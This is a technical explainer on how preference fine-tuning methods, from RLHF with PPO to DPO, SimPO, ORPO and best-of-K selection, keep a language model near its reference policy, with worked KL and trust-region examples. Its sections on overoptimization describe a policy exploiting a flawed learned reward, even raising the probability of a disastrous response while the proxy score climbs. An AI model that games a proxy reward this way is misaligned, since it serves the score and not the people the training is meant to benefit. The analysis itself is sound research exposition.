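# What keeps reward-ranking and direct preference methods close to the reference policy

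## The methods, the reference policy and the ways to stay near it

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training that shifts the model toward responses people prefer. Developers infer these preferences from comparisons in which a person, or another model standing in for one, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt, and in this role researchers call it a *policy*. Preference fine-tuning moves probability from some responses to others.

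The comparisons are limited and noisy, so a policy that fits them closely enough can score well while its text gets worse. The classic safeguard is a second, frozen model called the *reference policy*, usually the model that preference training starts from. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. From 2023 on, researchers published simpler methods that don't use reinforcement learning. RAFT, RRHF and SLiC-HF rank several responses and train on the result. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO train directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Some of these methods keep a form of distance penalty. With the others, the policy stays near its starting point only if something else keeps it there.

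### From demonstrations to the RLHF objective

The process starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train this model on prompts paired with good responses, maximizing the log probability of those responses. The SFT model then generates two responses to each of many prompts, and labelers mark the better one. The usual notation is $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one.

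Next comes the reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Developers often build it from the SFT model by adding one output layer. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a labeler prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

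Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a reward difference of one gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. The learned reward is reliable, at best, for responses like those the labelers compared.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), then samples responses from the policy, scores them and raises the probability of those that score well. If the score were the reward alone, the policy could wander into text that the reward model misjudges. The RLHF objective therefore subtracts a charge for distance:

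$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of prompts, KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) implemented the penalty by changing the reward of each sampled response to $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. The average of this reward over the policy's own samples equals the objective above. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the same objective, and notes that implementations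 usually spread the penalty over the tokens of a response but give the reward once, at the end.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes beta as setting how much reward justifies a departure of a given size from the reference policy. Beta does not limit how far the policy can move. The same beta can lead to different distances in different runs, which is why Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted it during training to steer the KL toward a chosen value.

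Researchers have given several reasons for the penalty, and a substitute may serve one but fail another. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, say that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues had a further reason in their style tasks. Their labelers judged only style, so the penalty had to keep outputs coherent and on topic, which made the reference policy part of the definition of a good answer.

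### Two directions of KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the two directions penalize different things. *Reverse KL*, the one in the RLHF objective, averages over the trained policy's responses. *Forward KL* averages over the reference policy's:

$$\text{reverse: } \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \text{forward: } \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

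With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After training, the policy gives them 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01, so it now rarely produces C.

$$\text{reverse} = 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.19\ln\tfrac{0.19}{0.3} + 0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.2} \approx 0.376 - 0.087 - 0.030 = 0.26$$

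$$\text{forward} = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.19} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.01} \approx -0.235 + 0.137 + 0.599 = 0.50$$

The drop in C's probability dominates the forward KL but barely affects the reverse KL, which is averaged over the trained policy's outputs, because that policy almost never produces C. If C's remaining 0.01 probability moved to B, forward KL would be infinite, while reverse KL would be only about 0.29 nats.

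If we swap the two policies, so that training starts from 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01 and ends at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the figures swap as well, and reverse KL becomes the larger. Reverse KL is more sensitive to a policy taking up responses that the reference policy would rarely give. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) chose it in *RAFT* for that reason, since a response that is impossible under the initial model stays impossible under the penalty.

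The example also shows the effect of beta. Suppose A earns a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0. In the original example, the new policy raises the expected reward by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.26 nats. The new policy therefore scores higher than the reference policy on the RLHF objective as long as beta is below about 1.16.

Estimating reverse KL requires samples from the policy being trained. Most of the simpler methods train on a fixed set of responses without sampling from the policy, so they have no direct estimate of the reverse KL that RLHF penalizes.

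### Drift and overoptimization

*Drift* is growth in the distance between the trained policy and the reference policy, whether or not quality suffers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use *overoptimization* to mean optimizing a learned score so far that the true objective gets worse. They distinguish a *proxy reward*, the learned score that training optimizes, from a *gold reward*, a better score that stands in for true quality. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Direct preference methods have no separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extend the term to them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. For these methods, the training loss can serve as the proxy, improving while the responses get worse.

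Drift can happen without overoptimization. Suppose A and B have the same proxy reward and the same gold reward, and training moves the policy's probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Reverse KL is now 0.10 nats, but neither reward has changed. A shift between two equally good phrasings of the same answer would have this effect.

A policy identical to the reference policy cannot have lost any quality, but one very close to it can have lost a lot. Let the reference policy give A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, where C is a rare and disastrous response with a gold reward of −100. A and B score 1 on both rewards, and the proxy mistakenly gives C a 2. If training raises C's probability to 0.01 at B's expense, the expected proxy reward rises from 1.001 to 1.010, while the expected gold reward drops from 0.90 to −0.01. The reverse KL is 0.014 nats, about a seventh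 of the KL from the harmless shuffle between A and B.

Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either reward, and that very small, well-aimed changes can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL. A low KL is therefore good evidence that a policy hasn't drifted, but much weaker evidence that it hasn't been overoptimized.

### Methods that rank or select responses

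RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) repeats three steps. The developer samples $K$ responses to each prompt in a batch from the current policy. The reward model scores them, and only the highest-scoring one survives, a selection known as best-of-K. The policy then trains on the survivors with an ordinary supervised loss:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_K\}} r(x,y), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RAFT}} = -\log \pi(y^{*} \mid x).$$

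The symbol $y^{*}$ stands for the surviving response and $y_1,\dots,y_K$ for the samples. A larger $K$ means harder selection, and the sampling temperature controls how varied the candidates are. Dong and colleagues also offer an optional KL penalty, which replaces the ranking score with

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial model and serves as the reference policy. This looks like the RLHF reward and does much less. The penalty affects training only by changing which sample wins. In the first round the current policy and the initial model are the same, so the logarithm is zero for every sample and the penalty has no effect. In later rounds it tips close contests toward responses that training has not already made more likely. The other limit on RAFT is implicit: it can only reinforce what the current policy happens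 to produce among $K$ tries, and a single best-of-K selection moves the distribution by a distance that grows roughly with the logarithm of $K$.

RRHF (rank responses to align with human feedback) uses the whole order of the responses. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, collect $k$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_k$ to a prompt, from the model itself, from other models or from people, and give each a reward $r_i$. The policy's own score for a response is its average log probability per token:

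$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\, p_i - p_j) \;-\; \log \pi(y_{i'} \mid x).$$

In these formulas $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in a response, $y_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$, $y_{i,<t}$ are the tokens before that one, and $i'$ is the index of the response with the highest reward. The sum in the ranking part runs over all pairs in which response $j$ has the higher reward, and a pair contributes only while the policy scores the worse response above the better one. The second part is an *SFT term*, a supervised loss on a good response, which still applies once the pairs are in the right order.

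Yuan and colleagues argue that RRHF needs no KL penalty because, in its standard form, it samples before training begins, whereas PPO samples from a policy that keeps changing. The argument works for one purpose of the penalty, which is to keep the reward model from having to score text from a policy that has moved, since RRHF's reward model scores a fixed set once. But sampling in advance does not limit how far the policy moves while fitting that set, and the argument does not apply to variants of RRHF that draw new samples during training.

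The third ranking method, SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback), contrasts one better response with one worse one. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC\text{-}HF}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y^{+} \mid x) + \log \pi(y^{-} \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi(y_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid x).$$

The better response is $y^{+}$ and the worse one is $y^{-}$. The margin $\delta$ is the gap between their log probabilities at which the first part of the loss reaches zero, and $\lambda$ weights the SFT term. The target text for the SFT term, $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is either the original supervised response or the best-ranked sample from the SFT model. Zhao and colleagues state that this term encourages the policy to stay close to the SFT model, much as a KL penalty would, without a second copy of the weights in memory. In one version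 of the method, the SFT model generates candidates and a trained ranker orders them to form the pairs. In the other, the pairs come directly from human comparisons of text that other models wrote.

An SFT term keeps a policy near its start only if the targets resemble what the reference policy would write. SLiC-HF's targets do so fairly well, but RRHF's may not, because the best response in a mixed set can come from a much stronger model. The term then pulls the policy toward that model's style.

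### Methods that train on pairs directly

DPO and IPO share one quantity, the change in the policy's preference between two responses relative to the reference policy:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

At the start of training the two policies are equal, so $h$ is zero. In the first three-response example, with A as the chosen response and C as the rejected one, $h$ is $0.47 + 3.00$, or about 3.5.

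Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, obtained DPO by solving the RLHF objective for the reward and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. What remains is a classification loss on pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h).$$

Beta is the coefficient of the original KL penalty, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the reward model. If the developer has the SFT model that generated the pairs, that model is the reference policy. If not, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between the reference policy and the data.

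IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces the logistic curve with a fixed target. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, frame the whole problem as finding preferred responses while staying close to a known reference policy, and give the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}.$$

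The IPO paper uses $\tau$ for the coefficient written here as $\beta$. The loss is smallest when $h$ equals $1/(2\beta)$, and it rises equally for equal distances above and below that target. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the target is 5. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues write the IPO loss as $(\beta h - 1)^2$, which makes the target gap $1/\beta$, twice as large for the same $\beta$.

The name SLiC also refers to more than one loss. In the general loss of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, "SLiC" means $\max(0,\, 1 - \beta h)$, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists SLiC-HF in the same form. That version replaces the original's SFT term with a reference ratio, so results for one are weak evidence about what keeps the other close to the reference policy. In its comparison of losses, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives a third form, which keeps the original hinge but applies the SFT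 term to the chosen response.

SimPO (simple preference optimization), Meng and colleagues' own method, drops the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

The lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ turn total log probabilities into averages per token, and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. Beta only scales the difference between these averages. It does not penalize distance from the reference policy, and its recommended values of 2.0 to 2.5 are not comparable with a beta in DPO. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the loss acts as a KL penalty. They say three practical factors keep the policy close: a small learning rate, preference data that cover many domains and tasks, and the robustness of large language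 models to forgetting.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the core of SimPO from an objective that replaces RLHF's penalty on KL to the reference policy with a reward for entropy, the spread of the policy's probabilities. (Length normalization and the margin are practical additions.) An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference is the uniform distribution over all responses, so it does not pull the policy toward the SFT model. They also interpret the margin as a partial substitute for what SimPO removed. In DPO, the reference policy contributes an offset, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$, which differs from pair to pair. SimPO uses the constant $\gamma$ instead. They hypothesize that the margin and the fixed dataset together partly compensate for the missing reference policy.

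ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) goes further and removes the separate SFT stage as well. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, train a pretrained model in a single step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}.$$

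$P(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability for the response, averaged per token on the log scale, and $\lambda$ weights the comparison against the SFT term. *RainbowPO* (2024), which proposes a framework for combining the improvements of several such methods, describes the SFT term as regularization. Hong and colleagues instead present supervised learning as the main task and the odds ratio as a mild penalty on the rejected style. Their reading fits the setup better, because ORPO starts from a model that cannot yet follow instructions well and the SFT term is there to move it. The term can anchor the policy to the chosen responses, but there is no SFT model for the policy to stay near.

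### Where each restraint sits

The table describes each method in its standard form. "Fixed" means that the responses exist before training begins and do not change when the policy changes.

| Method | KL in the score | Reference ratio in the loss | SFT term | Source of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Yes | No | No | Current policy, throughout training |
| RAFT | Optional, in the ranking score only | No | The whole loss is supervised, on the best of K | Current policy, anew in each round |
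| RRHF | No | No | Yes, on the highest-reward response | Fixed: the initial model, other models or people |
| SLiC-HF (original) | No | No | Yes, on a supervised target or the best-ranked sample | Fixed: the SFT model, or human comparisons of other models' text |
| "SLiC" in later papers | No | Yes, with a hinge | No | Fixed pairs |
| DPO | No | Yes | No | Fixed pairs, from the reference policy where possible |
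| IPO | No | Yes, with a target gap | No | Fixed pairs |
| SimPO | No | None by design | No | Fixed pairs; small learning rate as a further restraint |
| ORPO | No | None by design | Yes, as the main task | Fixed pairs |

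## What trust-region theory guarantees and how far it carries over

Apart from PPO and RAFT, the methods in the table train on fixed responses. The longer such a method trains, the less those responses resemble what the policy now produces. Reinforcement learning has a milder form of the same problem, because PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples. Trust-region theory addresses how far a policy can move from the one that produced its samples before estimates based on those samples become unreliable. The trust region is the set of policies within that distance. The theory gives a precise reason to stay close to the policy that produced the samples, but that policy is not the fixed reference policy of RLHF.

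### The improvement bound

In 2002, Kakade and Langford proved a bound of this kind, but only for new policies that follow the old policy with probability $1-\alpha$ and a candidate improvement with probability $\alpha$. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended it to any two policies. In the paper's setting, an agent passes through a series of states and picks an action in each. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

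Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the samples, $\pi$ the updated policy and $J$ the expected reward. The bound is

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; L_\mu(\pi) - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

The *surrogate* $L_\mu(\pi)$ estimates the new policy's reward from the old policy's samples alone. It adds the advantage of the new policy's choices to the old policy's reward, $J(\mu)$. The advantage is how much better these choices are than the old policy's average choice if the old policy takes over afterwards. The surrogate evaluates them only in states that the old policy visits, because the samples contain no others. The largest absolute advantage is $\epsilon$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below one that makes later rewards count for less.

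In this general version, $\alpha$ is the largest total variation (TV) distance between the two policies in any state. TV distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the earlier three-response example, the probabilities change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01, so the TV distance is 0.3.

The proof shows why the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two policies. Suppose they draw on the same random numbers, so that in each state they pick the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They visit the same states until they first disagree, and the surrogate correctly accounts for the effect of that disagreement. An error arises only if they disagree again later, in a state that the old policy might never have reached. The chance of two disagreements is of the order of $\alpha^2$, while the estimated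 gain shrinks only in proportion to $\alpha$, so for a small enough step the gain can outweigh the error.

If the new policy equals the old one, the penalty is zero and the right-hand side is $J(\mu)$. An algorithm that maximizes the right-hand side at every step can therefore never make the policy worse. This *monotonic improvement* guarantee assumes that the advantages are exact.

A limit on KL divergence also works, since squared TV is at most half the KL (Pinsker's inequality). TV is symmetric, so the inequality holds whether the KL averages over the old policy's actions, as in Schulman and colleagues, or the new policy's, as in the RLHF penalty. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to every divergence in a broad family that is at least some fixed multiple of squared TV.

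The theoretical penalty is too severe to use. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages of at most 1, the coefficient in front of $\alpha^2$ is 39,600. Schulman and colleagues note that this penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead caps the average KL over the sampled states, which gives up the strict guarantee. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) recovered a weaker guarantee that limits how much such a step can reduce the reward, with the limit depending on the size of the cap.

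### The version for language models

The original bound does not fit language models directly. Their training usually doesn't discount later tokens, and at $\gamma = 1$ the penalty becomes infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for responses of at most $T$ tokens with one reward for the whole response:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; L'_\mu(\pi) - 2\xi\, T(T-1)\, D^2,$$

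$$L'_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[r(x,y)\sum_t (\rho_t - 1)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the new to the old probability of a sampled token, $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward, and $D$ is the largest TV distance between the two next-token distributions in any context. The surrogate $L'_\mu$ now measures the estimated gain and excludes the old policy's reward. A response of $T$ tokens contains $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of positions, so the penalty equals $4\xi D^2$ for each pair in which the two policies could disagree at both positions.

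A response of 200 tokens has 19,900 such pairs. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and no next-token distribution moves by more than $D = 0.001$, a tenth of a percentage point, the penalty is about 0.08, so any update with an estimated gain above 0.08 is a real improvement. At $D = 0.01$ the penalty is about 8, while the estimated gain can be at most $2\xi T D$, which is 4. The bound then guarantees only that the reward will not fall by more than some number that is at least about 4, which is uninformative because rewards between −1 and 1 cannot fall by more than 2.

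By the same comparison, the bound can guarantee an improvement only if $D$ is below $1/(T-1)$. This limit is about 0.005 for 200 tokens and about 0.000125 for 8,000 tokens, the maximum context length in some of Qi and colleagues' experiments. The maximum in $D$ also covers every possible context, including those the policy almost never reaches. A single rare prefix after which the policy's most likely token has changed is enough to bring $D$ close to 1.

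Qi and colleagues prove a second bound that avoids both the maximum and the factor of $T^2$. Its penalty is $4\xi$ times the TV distance summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over the old policy's responses. They recommend it for long responses, where it is tighter than the first. The estimated gain can be at most $2\xi$ times the same sum, which is half the penalty, so this bound can limit how much performance falls but can never guarantee that it improves. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also calls the classical bounds vacuous for long responses. It combines several tighter bounds and enforces the limit on whole responses, which it presents as the first non-vacuous improvement guarantee for long-horizon training of language models.

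Another option is to treat the whole response as a single action. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states the bound in this form, with a penalty proportional to the largest KL on any prompt and a constant that depends only on the range of the reward. With one action there can be no second disagreement, so setting $T = 1$ in the bound above makes the penalty zero and the surrogate exact.

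Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, obtain a similar result token by token. If each token's advantage is multiplied by the product of all the ratios up to that point, the estimate equals the true improvement and needs no correction for distance. However, this estimate is harder to sample reliably. If every token in a 200-token response has a ratio of 1.05, the product is about 17,000, and a few such responses can dominate a batch. Closeness still matters because it keeps the estimate from being mostly noise.

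### PPO clipping as an approximate trust region

PPO replaces TRPO's explicit constraint with a cheaper rule. For each sampled token it maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. The clip function cuts the ratio off at the ends of the interval. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 20% likelier than it was, PPO has no incentive to raise it further, and the same applies in reverse to tokens with a negative advantage.

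PPO's ratio is linked to trust regions through TV, which equals half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over the old policy's tokens. PPO therefore limits a single-token estimate of TV, as both Qi and colleagues and Cai and colleagues point out. Qi and colleagues show that this estimate can be badly wrong. In their example, PPO clips a token that rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01 because its ratio is 100, although only about 0.01 of probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19 of probability, but its ratio of 0.81 is just inside the usual interval, so PPO leaves it unclipped.

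Even if clipping kept every ratio within the interval, the policy could still end up far outside the region where the bound applies. Li and colleagues show that the KL in any context would then be at most about $\varepsilon^2/2$, or 0.02 nats for $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which allows about 4 nats over 200 tokens. The corresponding limit on TV is 0.1 per token, and at that limit Qi and colleagues' penalty is almost 800. Clipping also does not keep the ratios inside the interval. It only removes the incentive to push a sampled token's ratio further out, and updates on other tokens can still move that ratio.

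The theory therefore inspired PPO's clipping but does not prove that it works, so the support for it is empirical. Developers have not settled what to clip. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip individual tokens, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld clip whole responses. When Cai and colleagues replaced PPO's clipping rule with one based on KL that also accounts for how probable the token was, average scores rose by 50% on mathematics benchmarks and 14% on coding benchmarks.

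### The previous policy and the fixed reference

The theorem uses distance from $\mu$, the policy that produced the current samples. In PPO, that policy changes with every batch. The KL penalty in RLHF measures distance from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which stays fixed throughout training. The two restraints are easy to confuse because many PPO implementations for RLHF use both, with clipping relative to the previous policy and a penalty relative to the reference policy.

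Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, make the difference explicit. Suppose each update maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL to the previous policy, and for simplicity treat a response as one action. The best new policy is then the previous one with each probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. After $k$ updates the result is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(k\, r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

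With a fixed reference, the optimal policy weights the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, however long training lasts. A penalty toward the previous policy applies this factor again at each update, so $k$ updates give the same policy as one fixed-reference penalty with coefficient $\beta/k$. Dai and Du describe the previous-policy penalty as regularizing the path and not the solution, since the policy takes smaller steps but ends up where it would have without a penalty.

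In the three-response example, suppose A earns a reward of 1, the other two responses earn 0, and $\beta$ is 1. With a penalty toward the fixed reference, A's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73 and stays there. With a penalty toward the previous policy, it also reaches 0.73 after one update, but then rises to 0.88 after two and more than 0.99 after five.

The fixed reference does not ensure stable updates. *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) notes that constraining an update toward a policy other than the sampling policy breaks the monotonic-improvement guarantee. Its method keeps the sampling policy's trust region and adds a second one, with a proof that this combination preserves the guarantee.

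Experiments by Qi and colleagues show how sensitive training can be to the choice of anchor. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Their method, which blocks updates based on estimated TV or KL distance, came close. In such training systems, one program generates the samples and another computes the gradients, and the two assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Training collapsed when they measured distance from the gradient program's probabilities instead of the sampling program's.

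In these runs, algorithms without any trust region collapsed even at learning rates on the order of one in a million. Meng and colleagues write that a small learning rate helps keep SimPO near its starting point, and this result is a reason not to rely on a small learning rate alone. The evidence is indirect because SimPO trains on fixed pairs and does not have the mismatch between two programs. Qi and colleagues also traced the collapse to at most 0.5% of the updates, those that cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a low-reward response. Blocking only these updates made training stable. This bears on DPO and SimPO, which also lower the probability of rejected responses, often in text that the policy would no longer write.

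In a single round of training on fixed responses from the SFT model, the two anchors coincide because the SFT model is both the policy that produced the samples and the reference policy. This is true of DPO when its pairs come from its reference policy, but the theorem still does not cover DPO, because it minimizes a classification loss and never estimates the surrogate gain. When the pairs come from other models, as they can in RRHF and SLiC-HF, the samples give little information about either anchor. RAFT draws new samples in each round, so its implicit restraint is tied to the previous policy, as it is in versions of DPO that update the reference policy during training.

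### The guarantee covers only the reward in use

In the bound, $J$ is the expected value of whatever reward the algorithm optimizes. If that reward is a learned proxy, the theorem guarantees that the expected proxy reward will not fall, but gives no guarantee about the gold reward.

The earlier example with the rare, disastrous response C shows how little protection this gives. Shifting probability from B to C raised the expected proxy reward, so it is an improvement by the theorem's standard. With a single action per response, the surrogate predicts the increase exactly. An algorithm that strictly followed the theory would accept this step and continue, even though the gold reward collapsed.

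A better trust region can make a proxy reward easier to exploit, because training no longer breaks down before the policy can exploit it. Qi and colleagues compared their method with a clipped baseline on Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using a learned reward model. The learned reward rose faster and ended higher with their method on both models. The gain seems to have been real here, since the Qwen model reached a length-controlled win rate of about 81% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses. That outcome depended on the quality of the reward model, and the trust region did not ensure it.

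Staying close to a fixed reference gives some protection against a wrong proxy. For any gold reward, the policy's loss in expected reward relative to the reference is at most the range of that reward multiplied by the TV distance between their response distributions. In the example with C, the range is 101, the distance is 0.009 and the loss is 0.91, which equals the bound. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.5 nats limits the loss to half the range. At 2 nats or more, the inequality adds no information because TV distance never exceeds 1. Trained policies often end up further from the reference than that, and the evidence on how gold reward behaves there comes from the scaling experiments.

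### Best-of-K as an implicit trust region

Best-of-K selection limits distance without a penalty. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive its distribution in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. They order all possible responses to a prompt from lowest to highest reward and give each a segment of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability under the reference policy. Sampling a response is then the same as drawing a point $u$ uniformly at random from the interval and taking the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-K draws $K$ points and takes the response for the largest.

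The largest of $K$ random points lies below $u$ with probability $u^K$, so its density is $K u^{K-1}$. The reference policy's density is 1 everywhere. If every segment is very short, the reverse KL between the two is

$$\int_0^1 K u^{K-1} \ln\!\big(K u^{K-1}\big)\, du \;=\; \ln K + (K-1)\int_0^1 K u^{K-1} \ln u \, du \;=\; \ln K - \frac{K-1}{K},$$

because the last integral equals $-1/K$. This comes to 1.20 nats for $K = 8$ and 2.50 nats for $K = 32$.

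Researchers long treated this formula as the exact KL of best-of-K, but Beirami and colleagues proved it is an upper bound. A long segment merges many points into one response, which can only reduce the divergence. With two equally likely responses, best-of-8 has a KL of 0.67 nats, and the KL never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for any $K$. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the $K$ samples. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2K(K-1)\delta$, which is negligible for most long responses. For prompts with one obvious answer, such as the capital of France, Beirami and colleagues found the bound loose even at $K$ around 20.

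Best-of-K has an advantage over a KL penalty as a restraint because it depends only on the order of the responses, whereas the distance that a given beta allows depends on the scale of the reward. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show in *BOND* that best-of-K is the exact solution of an RLHF objective with a beta of $1/(K-1)$, or about 0.14 for $K = 8$. The reward in that objective is essentially the logarithm of a response's rank among the reference policy's responses. They conjecture that a reward based on rank is harder to exploit, since it penalizes bad responses more than it favors excellent ones.

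Their formula for the distribution also implies that best-of-K multiplies the probability of any response by at most $K$. This is stronger than a limit on KL, which allows a sufficiently rare response to become many times more likely. In the example with C, best-of-8 raises the disaster's probability from 0.001 to no more than 0.008, even though the proxy ranks it first.

### What happens when selection repeats

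RAFT trains the policy on the selected responses and then selects again from the new policy's samples. If training reproduced the best-of-K distribution perfectly, the second round would pick the best of $K$ responses, each of which was already the best of $K$. That is the same as picking the best of $K^2$ responses from the original policy. After $t$ rounds it is best-of-$K^t$, as Sessa and colleagues show, and the KL from the original policy is

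$$t \ln K - \big(1 - K^{-t}\big).$$

When $K$ is 8, each round moves the policy at most 1.20 nats from the previous one. The distance from the original policy grows by about $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats, per round after the first. The last column of the table shows the effect of the same selection on response C, which the proxy ranks first and which starts with a probability of 0.001.

| Rounds at K = 8 | Equivalent single selection | KL from the original policy (nats, short segments) | Probability of C |
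|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 8 | 1.20 | 0.008 |
| 2 | Best of 64 | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| 3 | Best of 512 | 5.24 | 0.40 |
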